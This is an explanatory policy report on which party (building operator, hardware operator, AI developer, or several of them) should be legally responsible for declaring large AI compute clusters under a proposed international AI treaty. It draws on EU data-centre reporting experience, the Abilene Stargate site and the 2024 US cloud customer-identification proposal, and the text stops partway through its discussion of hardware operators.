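# Who should declare a large AI compute cluster: the building's owner, the cloud provider or the AI developer

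## What has to be declared, and who stands behind a large cluster

In AI, a cluster is a set of specialised chips networked closely enough to work on one job, such as training a large language model. The biggest clusters fill several buildings and draw hundreds of megawatts. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and very few companies can make them. Proposals for international agreements on AI therefore often start from the hardware, which is easier to find and count than software. These proposals would require each state to report the large clusters on its territory to the other states or to an international body.

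Most of those clusters are privately owned, so a government that has promised to report them needs someone in its own country to file a declaration. The declaration states that a cluster exists, where it is, what hardware it has and, under some proposals, what it is used for. The declarant is the party legally responsible for filing the declaration and for its accuracy. Choosing the declarant is harder when several companies are involved in a cluster, as they often are. One may own the building, another own the chips, a third run them and a fourth train models on them.

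### How a duty on a state becomes a duty on a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, but a company usually has no duty under it until a national law creates one. That law has to define a large cluster and specify who must declare it, what the declaration must contain, when it is due, and the consequences of a late or false declaration. A national authority then collects the declarations, checks them and compiles the register that the state hands over.

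The United States has used domestic law to bind private firms to other treaties. After it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations for private firms. After the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites both as precedents for binding private industry to an AI treaty. Even without such a treaty, officials have had to choose who must report, in the European Union's reporting scheme for data centres and in the reporting rule that the US government proposed in 2024.

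Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task). Their draft treaty dates from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, but the draft is still a good test case because it specifies numbers, deadlines and the contents of a register.

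### What the MIRI draft would have states report

The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents. One unit is 990 trillion half-precision operations per second, the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 units. This is a low threshold, since sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and a cluster of that size is about what a well-funded university lab has, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

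The number 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a cluster just under the threshold could therefore exceed the monitoring limit undetected but would find it impractical to reach the banned scale. A lower threshold would cover more of these runs but would be more difficult to enforce, since small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to locate, are unsure about those of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

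How the definition groups chips matters a good deal for the choice of declarant. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if fast links join them (more than 25 gigabits per second between machines), or if they share work over a network. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. The definition doesn't require the servers to belong to the same company, or even to be connected by a cable. On a literal reading, three firms that each keep one such server in a shared room would together have a covered cluster, possibly without any of them knowing.

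Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find its covered clusters, gather them into facilities open to monitoring, and submit a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's international secretariat and inspectorate. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, and serial numbers or other identifiers where available, as well as the connections between them. States would renew it at least every 90 days.

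They would also have to give 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, including transfers inside the country, and wait for approval. A broken or surplus chip would stay in the register until the Technical Body has arranged for someone to certify its destruction. The register would therefore need continual updating, and declarants would have to report to the state before its own deadlines. The state would need their information before each 90-day update is due, and would need to learn of a planned chip transfer more than 14 days ahead.

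Other articles cover what the chips are doing. The state must report any training run above 10²² operations before it starts, along with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Verification at the declared sites may include a declaration of workloads by "the CCC operator" (CCC is the draft's abbreviation for a covered chip cluster). The full set of facts therefore ranges from a street address to the source code of a training run, and at a site shared by several companies, probably no single company would have all of it.

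According to the notes to the draft, governments need not take over the chips, and a large data centre can stay where it is, in private hands, as long as the parties to the treaty can monitor it. The notes to the parallel treaty draft that accompanies the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies include the same provision and assign the monitoring to the domestic government and an international agency. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. For the United States, Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes with compensation, as one possible legal route.

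Moving small clusters would also affect the question of who declares them. A university that now keeps its machines in its own basement would instead own chips in somebody else's building, so the treaty would create more clusters with several organizations behind them.

The draft is much less clear about who files. Every duty in Article V, which covers locating and concentrating chips, falls on a state. Scher and colleagues note that a state can legally require reporting of all clusters above the threshold, but they don't specify who would report. Article II defines twenty terms, and "operator" is not one of them. According to MIRI's summary, Article IX has each state create or empower a domestic agency to enforce restrictions on research, but Article V has no equivalent for clusters. This is normal in a treaty, since governments like to fit such duties into their own law. However, two states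 could sign the same treaty, name different declarants and end up with registers of quite different quality.

### The roles, and the ways of renting

Five roles recur at large sites, whoever happens to fill them:

- The landlord owns the land or the building in which the cluster stands. Land and building can have different owners.
- The facility operator runs the building's power, cooling and physical security. It may or may not be the landlord.
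- The chip owner holds legal title to the chips. Sometimes this is a financing company that never operates them.
- The hardware operator installs, networks and administers the chips. Cloud providers usually play this part.
- The AI developer trains or runs models on the cluster, often as a renter.

A tenant is anyone who rents from the party above it in this chain. The term covers both those who rent space and those who rent computing, and what a tenant rents largely determines what it knows.

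In colocation, a provider supplies floor area, power and cooling, and customers bring and run their own machines. In wholesale colocation, a single customer takes a whole building, a hall or a large block of power, usually for many years. In retail colocation, many customers each take a few racks or a locked cage in the same room, on shorter contracts. The three-server problem would arise in retail colocation, because each customer knows only its own rack, and only the company that runs the room can notice that the racks together exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Even that company may know more about how much power a cage draws than about what the cage contains.

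In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider runs the machines and a layer of software on them, and the customer uses a share of their capacity over the network. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole machines and controls their software from the operating system up. The provider still knows which machines it has rented out, where they are and who is renting them, but it sees little of what runs on them. Large AI developers tend to want many thousands of whole machines at once, so providers are likely to know least about the software running on the biggest clusters.

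Cloud providers often own the chips they rent out, but not always. Oracle (2026) reported in its annual results in June that the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware portions of its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion. When the customer supplies the hardware, the company that administers the chips may not be the one that paid for them, so a law that used "cloud provider" and "chip owner" as synonyms would get such cases wrong.

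### Three arrangements in late 2026

The simplest arrangement is a campus that one company owns and uses. Meta's Prometheus comes close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and public filings, lists it under Meta's ownership at 676 megawatts, and Meta trains its own models. If Meta also owns the land and buildings and rents no capacity to others, it fills all five roles for as long as it keeps the site. However, Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings as one data centre when they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, so its list is better evidence about who owns the chips than about who owns the land. The same caution applies to the largest site on the list, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. When one company does fill all five roles, the choice of declarant hardly matters, because every rule would pick that company.

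Abilene, in west Texas, is at the other end of the scale, with a different company at almost every level from the land to the chips. Its eight buildings are the flagship of Stargate, the programme of giant data centres for OpenAI. Baxtel's trade directory entry *Lancium* covers the land. Crusoe (2025), the buildings' developer, announced who was paying for them, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the lease. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, as updated on November 1, 2026, covers the chips and their user.

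| Role | Who holds it | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord (land) | Lancium, which also owns the electrical infrastructure | Owns it; leases the land to Crusoe, term not established | Baxtel |
| Landlord (buildings) | A joint venture of Crusoe, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Owns them; leases them to Oracle for 15 years | Crusoe; SiliconANGLE |
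| Facility operator | Probably Crusoe | Not established | Inferred from Epoch AI |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Until it sells or scraps them | Epoch AI |
| Hardware operator | Oracle, which rents the computing to OpenAI | Up to the length of its lease | SiliconANGLE |
| AI developer | OpenAI | Not established | Epoch AI |

The entry for the facility operator is the least certain. Epoch AI notes in passing that Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the facility, which makes Crusoe the likely operator. The size of the site is also an estimate, though a careful one, of 1.019 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, and Epoch AI infers from the pace of construction that the last two were running by November. At the estimated size, Abilene is about 64,000 times the threshold in the MIRI draft.

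Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents without a declaration. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that satellite and aerial images can leave it unclear who owns the chips at a site and who uses them. For large sites, a declaration is therefore useful because it provides the serial numbers, the names and the use. For small clusters, it may be the only way the state learns that they exist.

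Abilene also shows the problem with leaving "operator" undefined. Crusoe probably operates the building, Oracle operates the machines and OpenAI operates the training runs, so each could say in good faith that the word means one of the other two.

Fifteen years is a usual lease length for Oracle. TechRadar quoted a company filing that listed $248 billion in further lease commitments as of November 30, 2025, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, on terms of 15 to 19 years. A state would renew its register about sixty times during one fifteen-year lease. The party at the bottom of the chain can change much sooner than the lease ends, and plans for the plot next door changed before anyone had installed a chip there. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, the site began as an extension for OpenAI and Oracle, reportedly drew interest from Nvidia and Meta, and went to Microsoft.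 O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* that OpenAI had dropped the expansion in March 2026. Crusoe (2026) expects to energise the first of Microsoft's two buildings in mid-2027.

When those buildings open, there will be ten on adjoining land. Lancium is the landowner and Crusoe the developer for all ten. Eight will hold Oracle's chips for OpenAI, and two will hold Microsoft's chips, probably for Microsoft's own use. A declaration that gave only an address and a chip total would combine two rival companies' hardware in one entry.

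OpenAI's place in the chain also varies. Epoch AI reads the 2025 announcements to mean that SoftBank, rather than Oracle, will own the hardware at two other Stargate sites, in Milam County, Texas, and in Ohio. In August 2026, OpenAI leased data center space itself, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A law that described the AI developer as a cloud provider's customer would cover OpenAI's role at Abilene but not at that campus.

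The third arrangement involves a financing vehicle, a company that investors set up to hold one asset or group of assets, so that lenders can rely on those assets and their income whatever happens to the parent. Single-site companies of this general sort often own the buildings. A tax-abatement agreement with Haskell County, Texas, lists a Delaware company, Haskell DC Owner, LLC, as the owner of the land and planned structures. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation for a $384 million fit-out of a data hall lists Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC as the building's owner and has a separate field for the tenant. An outsider could not tell from either company's name which firm to contact about the chips.

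There is less evidence for chips, but one Texas site shows what the pattern can look like. The Texas Comptroller, the state's tax office, keeps a list of data centres with codes that appear to stand for owner, occupant and operator. For a site named HELO1 DC, the Comptroller lists Galaxy Helios I as the owner and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, as the occupant. It lists two operators, Galaxy Helios I, presumably for the building, and Coreweave Compute Acquisition Co. III, LLC, whose name suggests it is a subsidiary for buying computing equipment. The list does not prove that this subsidiary owns the chips or has borrowed against them. If it does own them, the chip owner at HELO1 is a legal entity that may have no engineers of its own, and CoreWeave's staff operate the hardware.

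How long such an arrangement lasts depends on contracts that are not in a tax list. HELO1's entry includes a date in June 2021, and its codes go up to a third owner and a second occupant, which suggests that the names have already changed at least once. Ownership of the chips could also change through a loan default, since title may pass to the lenders while the chips stay in their racks. The MIRI draft would have the Technical Body track sales of AI chips within a country as well as their movements, so a change of title could matter under the treaty even if the chips don't move. But at a site like this, a rule that simply put the duty to declare on "the owner" would apply to a company that may know little about the cluster beyond the loan schedule.

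### Four candidate answers

Legislators who have to name a declarant have four main options:

- The building's operator should declare, because a building stays put and whoever runs it controls the power and the doors.
- The company that runs the hardware should declare, because it installs the chips and can list them by type and serial number.
- The AI developer should declare, because it knows what the cluster is for and decides what runs on it.
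- Several of these companies should each declare the facts they hold, and the national authority should match their filings.

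## The case for making the building's operator declare

Buildings are easier to keep track of than chips or companies. A crew could truck the chips at Abilene elsewhere, and any company in the chain could sell its share of the site, but the eight buildings would stay where they are, with the same grid connection. The company that runs the building is therefore a natural one to ask if a state wants its list of clusters to stay accurate for years.

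Organizations with no stake in the cluster also keep records of large buildings. A property developer needs permission to build, and filings like the Texas ones described above name a building's owner. An electricity supplier meters the site's consumption and bills a customer for it. An authority could compare its declarations with permits and electricity accounts, then write to any large electricity consumer that had not filed a declaration. Most countries have no comparable public records for chips.

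The building's operator is often involved in a project before its customers are. When OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion and Microsoft took it on, the intended user changed but Crusoe remained the developer. Crusoe could declare Microsoft's two buildings today, months before the first has power, whereas under a rule that started from the chips there would be nothing to declare yet.

In retail colocation, the operator may be the only party that can see a cluster, as with the three eight-chip servers in a shared room. The operator also controls physical access to the site. If inspectors need to visit, or the state wants notice before a truckload of servers leaves, the people at the gate probably work for the operator or its contractor.

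### Landlord or facility operator

Most of these advantages belong to the facility operator, while the landlord may do little more than collect rent. A single-site company like Haskell DC Owner, LLC may have no employees who have been inside its building. A landlord that has let the whole site on a long lease may be unable to check its own declaration without the tenant's permission to enter.

The argument that the building outlasts its tenants applies better to the owner than to the operator, because a contract to run a building can end long before a lease does. The owner is also easy to find in a land register and has an asset that the state can seize if nobody pays a fine.

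Even so, lawmakers have good reason to choose the operator. A reporting duty works best when it falls on someone who can find out the facts and correct errors. The operator has staff on site, reads the meters and signs the service contracts with customers. An owner without staff would have to get this information from the operator and pass it on. The law can still require the operator to name the owner.

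### How the European scheme works

The European Union already requires data centre operators to report, though for energy efficiency rather than AI. Directive (EU) 2023/1791, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires member states to make "owners and operators" of data centres publish information about them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules, makes only the operators "the reporting entities". Each operator must give the name and contact details of both owner and operator, so the report identifies the owner without the owner having to file one.

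The duty applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand, meaning the combined nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment inside. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 500 kW would supply roughly 600 H100-equivalents, nearly 40 times the threshold in the MIRI draft. The 500 kW applies to the whole data centre rather than to each customer, so a 16-chip cluster in a large colocation building would be inside a reporting site, but its consumption would be reported only as part of the building's total.

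The Commission distinguished three types of data centre, and the word "operator" covers a different set of jobs in each.

| Type | What the operator manages | Who manages the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | The building and the IT services, for the company's own needs | The operator |
| Colocation | Space, security, network access, power and cooling | The customers |
| Co-hosting | The same, plus the servers and storage on which customers run their services | The operator |

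At an enterprise or co-hosting site, the reporting company runs both the building and the machines, so it can look up almost anything the authority asks for. Colocation is the only test of the facility operator as a separate declarant, because the operator then has to report on machines that belong to somebody else.

Abilene would probably count as colocation under these definitions, since Oracle installs and manages its own servers in a building that another company appears to run. But the Commission defined a colocation operator as a company that "manages and sells" the space and power, while at Abilene a joint venture leases out the buildings and Crusoe probably manages them. It defined a colocation customer as one that "owns and manages" its equipment, which excludes a cloud company that runs chips owned by a financing vehicle. The scheme would not cover OpenAI, which rents computing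 from Oracle. A law on AI clusters would need to revise these definitions before using them.

Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024 and must file by 15 May each year from 2025. Each report covers the previous calendar year. An operator with several data centres must file separately for each location. If a campus houses several data centres, the operator of each one files for it. At Abilene, this rule would help keep Oracle's and Microsoft's hardware in separate entries. The reported location is less precise than a treaty register would need, because operators give a municipality code instead of a street address.

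Some of the required figures concern the customers' equipment, including server computing capacity, storage capacity and data traffic in and out. Under Article 3(3), colocation operators "may gather" such figures from their customers, if necessary through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". According to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), the anonymity is meant to protect confidentiality and prevent anti-competitive behaviour, but by August 2024 the Commission had not explained how the mechanism should work.

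The Commission allowed operators to ask customers for information but did not require customers to answer. It must have expected that some would not, because the same article let colocation operators estimate the server and storage figures in the first two rounds, as long as they stated what percentage of the computer-room floor their information covered. For installed power, an operator that cannot determine what its customers have installed can instead report the maximum IT load the building can support, which it knows from the building's design.

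### What the first round produced

In the first round, 770 data centres reported, about 35% of an estimated 2,199, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by the consultancy EY and two research institutes. The 35% is at best a rough measure of compliance, because the estimate of 2,199 relies heavily on a voluntary commercial directory and the consultants could not tell how many of those data centres were above 500 kW. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above that size. Most of the others were smaller, and some of these were covered by Germany's lower threshold of 300 kW.

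The consultants needed a commercial directory because no member state could supply a full count of the data centres within its borders. This is a problem for the argument from permits and meters. The records of planning offices and electricity suppliers may well have been enough to produce a count, but evidently nobody had put them together. Making the building's operator declare doesn't give the authority a list of buildings, and without a list it can't tell who has failed to file.

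Reporting rates varied widely between countries that had all named the same declarant. Germany had reports from 335 of an estimated 456 data centres (73%), France from half, Ireland from 18 of 123 (15%) and Sweden from 7 of 103 (7%). Six countries contributed no usable data.

Much of the low turnout in the first round probably comes from how governments set up the scheme. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, counted 21 countries that had not yet passed the national legislation required for reporting. Three had not appointed the official who controls access to the database, so operators there could not file. Only Germany and the Netherlands had laws that carried penalties. The low turnout is weak evidence against choosing the operator, because a different declarant in Slovakia or Romania would have faced the same unfinished system.

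The data centres that did report filled in most of the form. The consultants counted an entry as valid unless it was blank, or zero where zero would make no sense.

| Item reported | Valid entries |
|---|---|
| Year the data centre began operating | 100.0% |
| Floor area of the computer rooms | 98.8% |
| Total energy consumption | 96.9% |
| Energy consumption of IT equipment | 96.3% |
| Installed IT power demand | 93.9% |
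| Type of data centre | 92.7% |
| Total water input | 90.6% |
| Energy from back-up generators | 78.1% |
| Average temperature of waste heat | 73.2% |

Nearly all of these are facts about the building, and the entries for those that matter most for finding a cluster, such as power and floor area, are close to complete. This is the best available evidence for making the operator declare. But the consultants analysed only the indicators they needed for their efficiency calculations. They published no such percentages for server capacity, storage capacity or data traffic, which a colocation operator relies on its customers to report.

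A completed form can still contain errors. The European Commission's consultants judged 76.8% of the reporting data centres reliable overall. But 183 data centres gave implausible figures on a check that compares a site's energy use with its installed power. Some of these figures implied that a site had run at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

The average installed IT power was 17,075 kW, against a median of 1,287 kW. Dividing the average energy use of IT equipment by the average installed power gives only about 905 hours a year at full power, roughly a tenth of the time. A few operators probably entered their capacity in the wrong unit, a mistake the consultants also list among the likely causes of outliers. Installed power is the figure an authority would most want from a building's operator, because it gives a first clue to how many chips might be inside. A register of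 AI clusters would therefore need automatic checks from the start.

Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centres that reported, enterprise sites 29% and co-hosting sites 16%. These shares don't show whether colocation operators were less likely to file, since colocation is also the most common type. In the consultants' illustrative table for Germany, 99 of 203 colocation sites reported, compared with 95 of 158 enterprise sites and 36 of 168 co-hosting sites. These figures are shaky, because they account for only 230 of Germany's 335 reports. If they are roughly right, co-hosting operators had the lowest reporting rate even though they manage the servers themselves, so difficulty with tenants cannot be the whole explanation for missing reports.

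The consultants found that many colocation operators have no direct access to their customers' performance data, and that service agreements and confidentiality clauses often forbid operators to share it without consent. In buildings with many customers, some operators had no total figures for the whole site.

### Tenants who would not answer

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres and advises about 100 member organisations, gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. In a March 2025 briefing for the Commission's consultants, it called the duty to collect figures from tenants "unworkable in practice". It said some tenants had refused to disclose their server capacity and data traffic, saying they had no legal obligation to do so. Some had also refused to accept clauses in existing or future contracts requiring them to provide the data.

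Under the text of the 2024 regulation, those tenants seem to have been legally right. The Commission had put the duty on operators alone, so an operator could be liable for a missing figure even if the only company that had it was free to withhold it.

Even when tenants cooperated, colocation operators had no way to check their numbers, and the Commission had not prescribed a standard way to calculate them. Dietrich, Uptime's research director for sustainability, gives the example of Equinix, a large colocation company that made its tenants supply the data. The regulation called for the servers' working capacity, but Equinix told tenants to report how efficiently the servers used power. It also asked for the wrong storage figure. Another operator was considering sending its tenants a general letter and hoping that nobody would reply.

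For AI clusters, the behaviour of the largest tenants matters most. According to Dietrich, several hyperscalers (the giant cloud and internet companies) refused to give their data to the database or to their colocation operators, and told those operators not to report on any building where the hyperscaler was the sole tenant. Uptime's briefing gives a milder account, in which at least two hyperscale tenants had directed operators to treat all reporting data on such buildings as confidential. In both accounts, the tenants' pressure covered facts about the building itself, which the operator knew.

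The biggest AI clusters tend to fill whole buildings for one customer. A facility operator's declaration would be most useful in that arrangement, but the tenant would also have the most influence over the operator. These tenants are hard to refuse. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* names Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the biggest customers of colocation companies in the EU. A tenant's instruction doesn't cancel the operator's legal duty, but an operator that earns most of its rent from one tenant may choose to risk a fine rather than a dispute with that tenant.

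The tenants' fear of publication had some basis. The Commission had promised to keep reports on individual data centres confidential and publish only totals, but the Netherlands passed a law to release the individual reports and posted all the 2024 forms. The worry continued into the second round of reporting in 2025, which Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes as "compromised by concerns over confidentiality". A treaty like MIRI's would send the register to an international body, giving tenants even more reason to worry about who might read it.

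The Dutch forms also showed that one colocation operator had merged nine data centres into a single report. This is a minor problem for energy statistics, because the totals are still usable without figures for each site. In a register of AI clusters it would defeat the purpose, because nobody could tell which of the nine addresses held the chips. The Commission had already required a separate report for each location, so preventing the mistake would have taken someone to reject the form rather than better wording.

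Uptime's evidence is somewhat weak because its accounts of refusals come mainly from unnamed colocation operators, who had an interest in blaming their tenants, and it gives no count of how many tenants refused. The Dutch forms are stronger evidence because they are public. They also show that tenants are not solely to blame, since Microsoft and Google filed incomplete or incorrect forms for data centres in the Netherlands that they own and operate themselves, with no tenant to obstruct them.

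### The operators' objection

Colocation companies object to having to report on machines they don't own. Their trade body, the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), says in *Energy Efficiency Directive* that operators neither own their clients' IT equipment nor have access to it. In *Draft delegated act on a Union rating scheme for data centres (EED)*, its response to the first regulation, EUDCA said that data traffic in particular was hard to report and asked the Commission to take account of how colocation works. It also called for a lower reporting threshold, which would bring more data centres into the scheme, so it was not simply trying to keep its members out.

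The objection is serious because an operator that cannot open a customer's cage can only repeat what the customer has told it. If the customer lies about its chips, the operator will sign a false declaration. To check, the operator would have to demand inspection rights, and customers rent private cages partly to avoid inspection.

Dietrich replies that compliance is "a shared responsibility". He says operators need their tenants' help to meet the directive's requirements, and that tenants are wrong to think the burden falls on the operator alone. This fairly describes how the scheme would have to work, but the regulation did not divide the responsibility between them. Uptime recognises this, since it wants the companies that run the servers to report their capacity directly.

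Another possible reply is to ask the facility operator for less. It can report the building's address, electrical capacity and metered consumption, along with each customer's name, move-in date and contracted power. The first-round results suggest that operators can supply most building-level facts when they choose to. EUDCA's objection would barely apply to a duty limited to these facts.

Making the operator declare would also leave much of the MIRI register empty. The operator of a colocation site could not confirm the type, number and serial numbers of the chips or the links between them, let alone a training run. The anonymous mechanism in Article 3(3) would have to be removed, because a state looking for clusters needs to know which customer has which machines.

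### What the 2026 revisions change

The European Commission revised the scheme in 2026, mainly to add a public label that rates each data centre from A to G on its energy and water use. It kept the operator as the reporting party. Under the first draft in March, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), colocation operators still "may" set up a way to collect figures from their customers, and the customers still had no duty to respond.

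The draft dealt with the colocation problem mostly by requiring less of operators. The 2024 regulation had let colocation operators estimate server and storage capacity for only two reporting rounds, and the draft would let them do so indefinitely. It would also drop the data traffic figures, which the Commission said the energy label did not need and parts of the industry had found difficult to report. But a register of AI clusters could not leave out information about the chips, so a government that relied on the same operators to declare would have to get it from someone else.

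Other changes in the draft would be more useful to copy. By 15 August each year, member states would report to the database whether reporting from their territory was complete, which would at least make them consider which operators were missing. Operators of unfinished data centres could report voluntarily, giving the performance they expected after two years of operation. If such reporting were compulsory for AI clusters, a state would know about a site before any chips arrived. The draft also exempted data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection. This exemption is normal in an energy law, but in an agreement between rival states it would leave out some of the clusters they worry about most.

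A second draft followed on 2 July. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the compulsory duties still applied to operators of data centres of 500 kW or more. Operators would have to measure the energy consumption of IT equipment at each rack, whereas the March version had allowed measurement further up the power supply. The change was meant to make the efficiency rating more accurate, but it would also show colocation operators in much more detail how much power their customers draw, without their having to ask the customers.

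The European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinise it before it took effect, and that the first labels were due in 2027. The same day, the Commission opened a consultation on minimum performance standards for data centres. It plans to propose a law on these standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

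The label may increase reporting more than any change in the wording would. Linklaters expects it to affect access to green finance and public procurement decisions, so an operator that doesn't report could lose money. Declaring an AI cluster brings no such benefit. The state would have to create a reason to file, perhaps by making a declaration a condition of the building permit or the grid connection. Both are easier to withhold from the building's operator than from a company renting from one of its tenants.

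## The case for making the company that runs the hardware declare

The hardware operator's records already contain most of what the building's operator cannot supply. Oracle has to know which machines it has installed at Abilene, where each one sits and how they connect in order to repair them and bill OpenAI for their use. Oracle could probably fill in nearly all of the MIRI draft's register from its own inventory, while Crusoe and OpenAI would both have to ask Oracle for the information.

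The hardware operator also learns of changes early. Chips fail and newer models replace older ones, so the entry for a site as large as Abilene would soon be out of date. The company that schedules the replacements can give the draft's 14 days' notice as part of its ordinary planning, while the building's operator might not learn of a delivery until it has to provide a loading bay.

Billing offers some protection against false declarations. If an operator declared half its chips but rented out all of them, its invoices would contradict its filing, and an auditor could ask customers for their copies. This check fails when a company uses its own cluster, because nobody outside the company receives an invoice.

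### Compute providers as intermediaries

The argument for regulating AI through these companies predates the MIRI draft. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) noted that governments often relied on AI developers to report on themselves, although developers had growing incentives to obscure the results. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that many developers rent it. The company that supplies it, which the paper called a compute provider, could therefore act as an intermediary for the government, as banks do when they check customers for signs of money laundering.

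Under one proposal, cloud providers would secure models and data against theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and restrict access for customers who broke the rules. Airlines already do similar things for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

The proposal relied on information that providers already collect for billing and running their machines. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to measure how much computing a customer used and to recognise a large training run without reading its code or data. They also argued that the burden would fall on few companies. They listed nine as the most notable hyperscalers: Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Google.

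That list gives a fair picture of who ran the largest clusters in 2024, though it omits CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, which are now important. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would also cover university departments and small firms that have never dealt with a regulator of computing, so the list is a poor guide to who would file under it. The argument from small numbers therefore supports making the hardware operator declare large clusters, but has little bearing on smaller ones.

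Heim and colleagues treated reporting to the authorities as related to the four functions but distinct from them. A provider can keep records and share them only when an official asks, but a declarant has to report without being asked. The paper is therefore better evidence that hardware operators have the right facts than that they should file the declaration. Heim and colleagues also meant their proposals to complement the regulation of AI developers, and they didn't suggest that a provider could take over the developers' duties.

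Heim and colleagues focused on providers that "own and operate data centers", and on legal entities rather than physical locations. This treats the building's owner, its operator and the hardware operator as one company, which was a reasonable simplification for hyperscalers with their own campuses but doesn't fit Abilene, where Oracle runs only the machines. Heim and colleagues also counted companies that supply computing mainly to themselves, such as Meta, so that an AI company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. A law on clusters would need the same provision.

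The US has since adopted parts of this programme, mostly for a different purpose. The paper used President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI as its case study and recommended extending the order's record-keeping from foreign customers to domestic ones that train leading models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The later US rules on information about cloud companies' customers are export controls, and they mainly address whether Chinese companies can use American chips.

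### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

The first American attempt to regulate at this level came about two months before the paper. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), published on 29 January, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, a check that banks call "know your customer" (KYC). The companies would also have had to report the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

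The proposal applied to providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out basic computing resources on which customers run software they choose.

| Term | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|
| Product | A service that supplies processing, storage, networks or similar resources, including bare-metal rental and free trials |
| US provider | Any US person that offers such a product, including the foreign branches of US companies |
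| Customer | Anyone who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account |
| Reseller | Anyone who holds an account in order to offer the product on to a third party |
| Beneficial owner | An individual who has substantial control of a customer or at least 25% of its ownership |

The Department of Commerce included bare-metal rental, so a provider could not escape the duty by leaving the operating system to the customer. That would have been the most obvious loophole for large AI developers, which tend to rent whole machines.

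Colocation probably falls outside the definition of the product, which doesn't mention it and describes a consumer who "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". A colocation customer controls all of its hardware. There is some doubt, because "typically" allows exceptions and many colocation companies also sell network connections, which are on the list of resources. But a regulator who wanted to include the company that runs the building would surely have written something clearer.

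At Abilene, then, Oracle would be a provider and Crusoe would not. That would be true even if OpenAI had supplied some of the chips, because the definition depends on who manages the hardware, not who paid for it. This makes it a better starting point for a law on clusters than a definition based on ownership, which would shift the duty to declare each time a lender took over the chips.

Other features of the proposal would not carry over. If a provider established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rules would not have applied to that customer's account. OpenAI's account with Oracle would presumably have been exempt, so the proposal would have had no effect on Stargate's flagship site. The rules would also not have covered a company that trains models on its own machines, as Meta does, because it has no account with a provider.

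The required records described customers rather than machines, so an authority that read all of them would have a good list of foreign renters but not of clusters. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider had to obtain the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It also had to record where the customer would use the service, which could be thousands of miles from the chips. The provider had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

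The treatment of resellers is more useful. A US provider had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own identity checks, so contracts would pass the duty down to companies that US officials might struggle to reach. A company that only resold a US provider's product could adopt that provider's programme by agreement.

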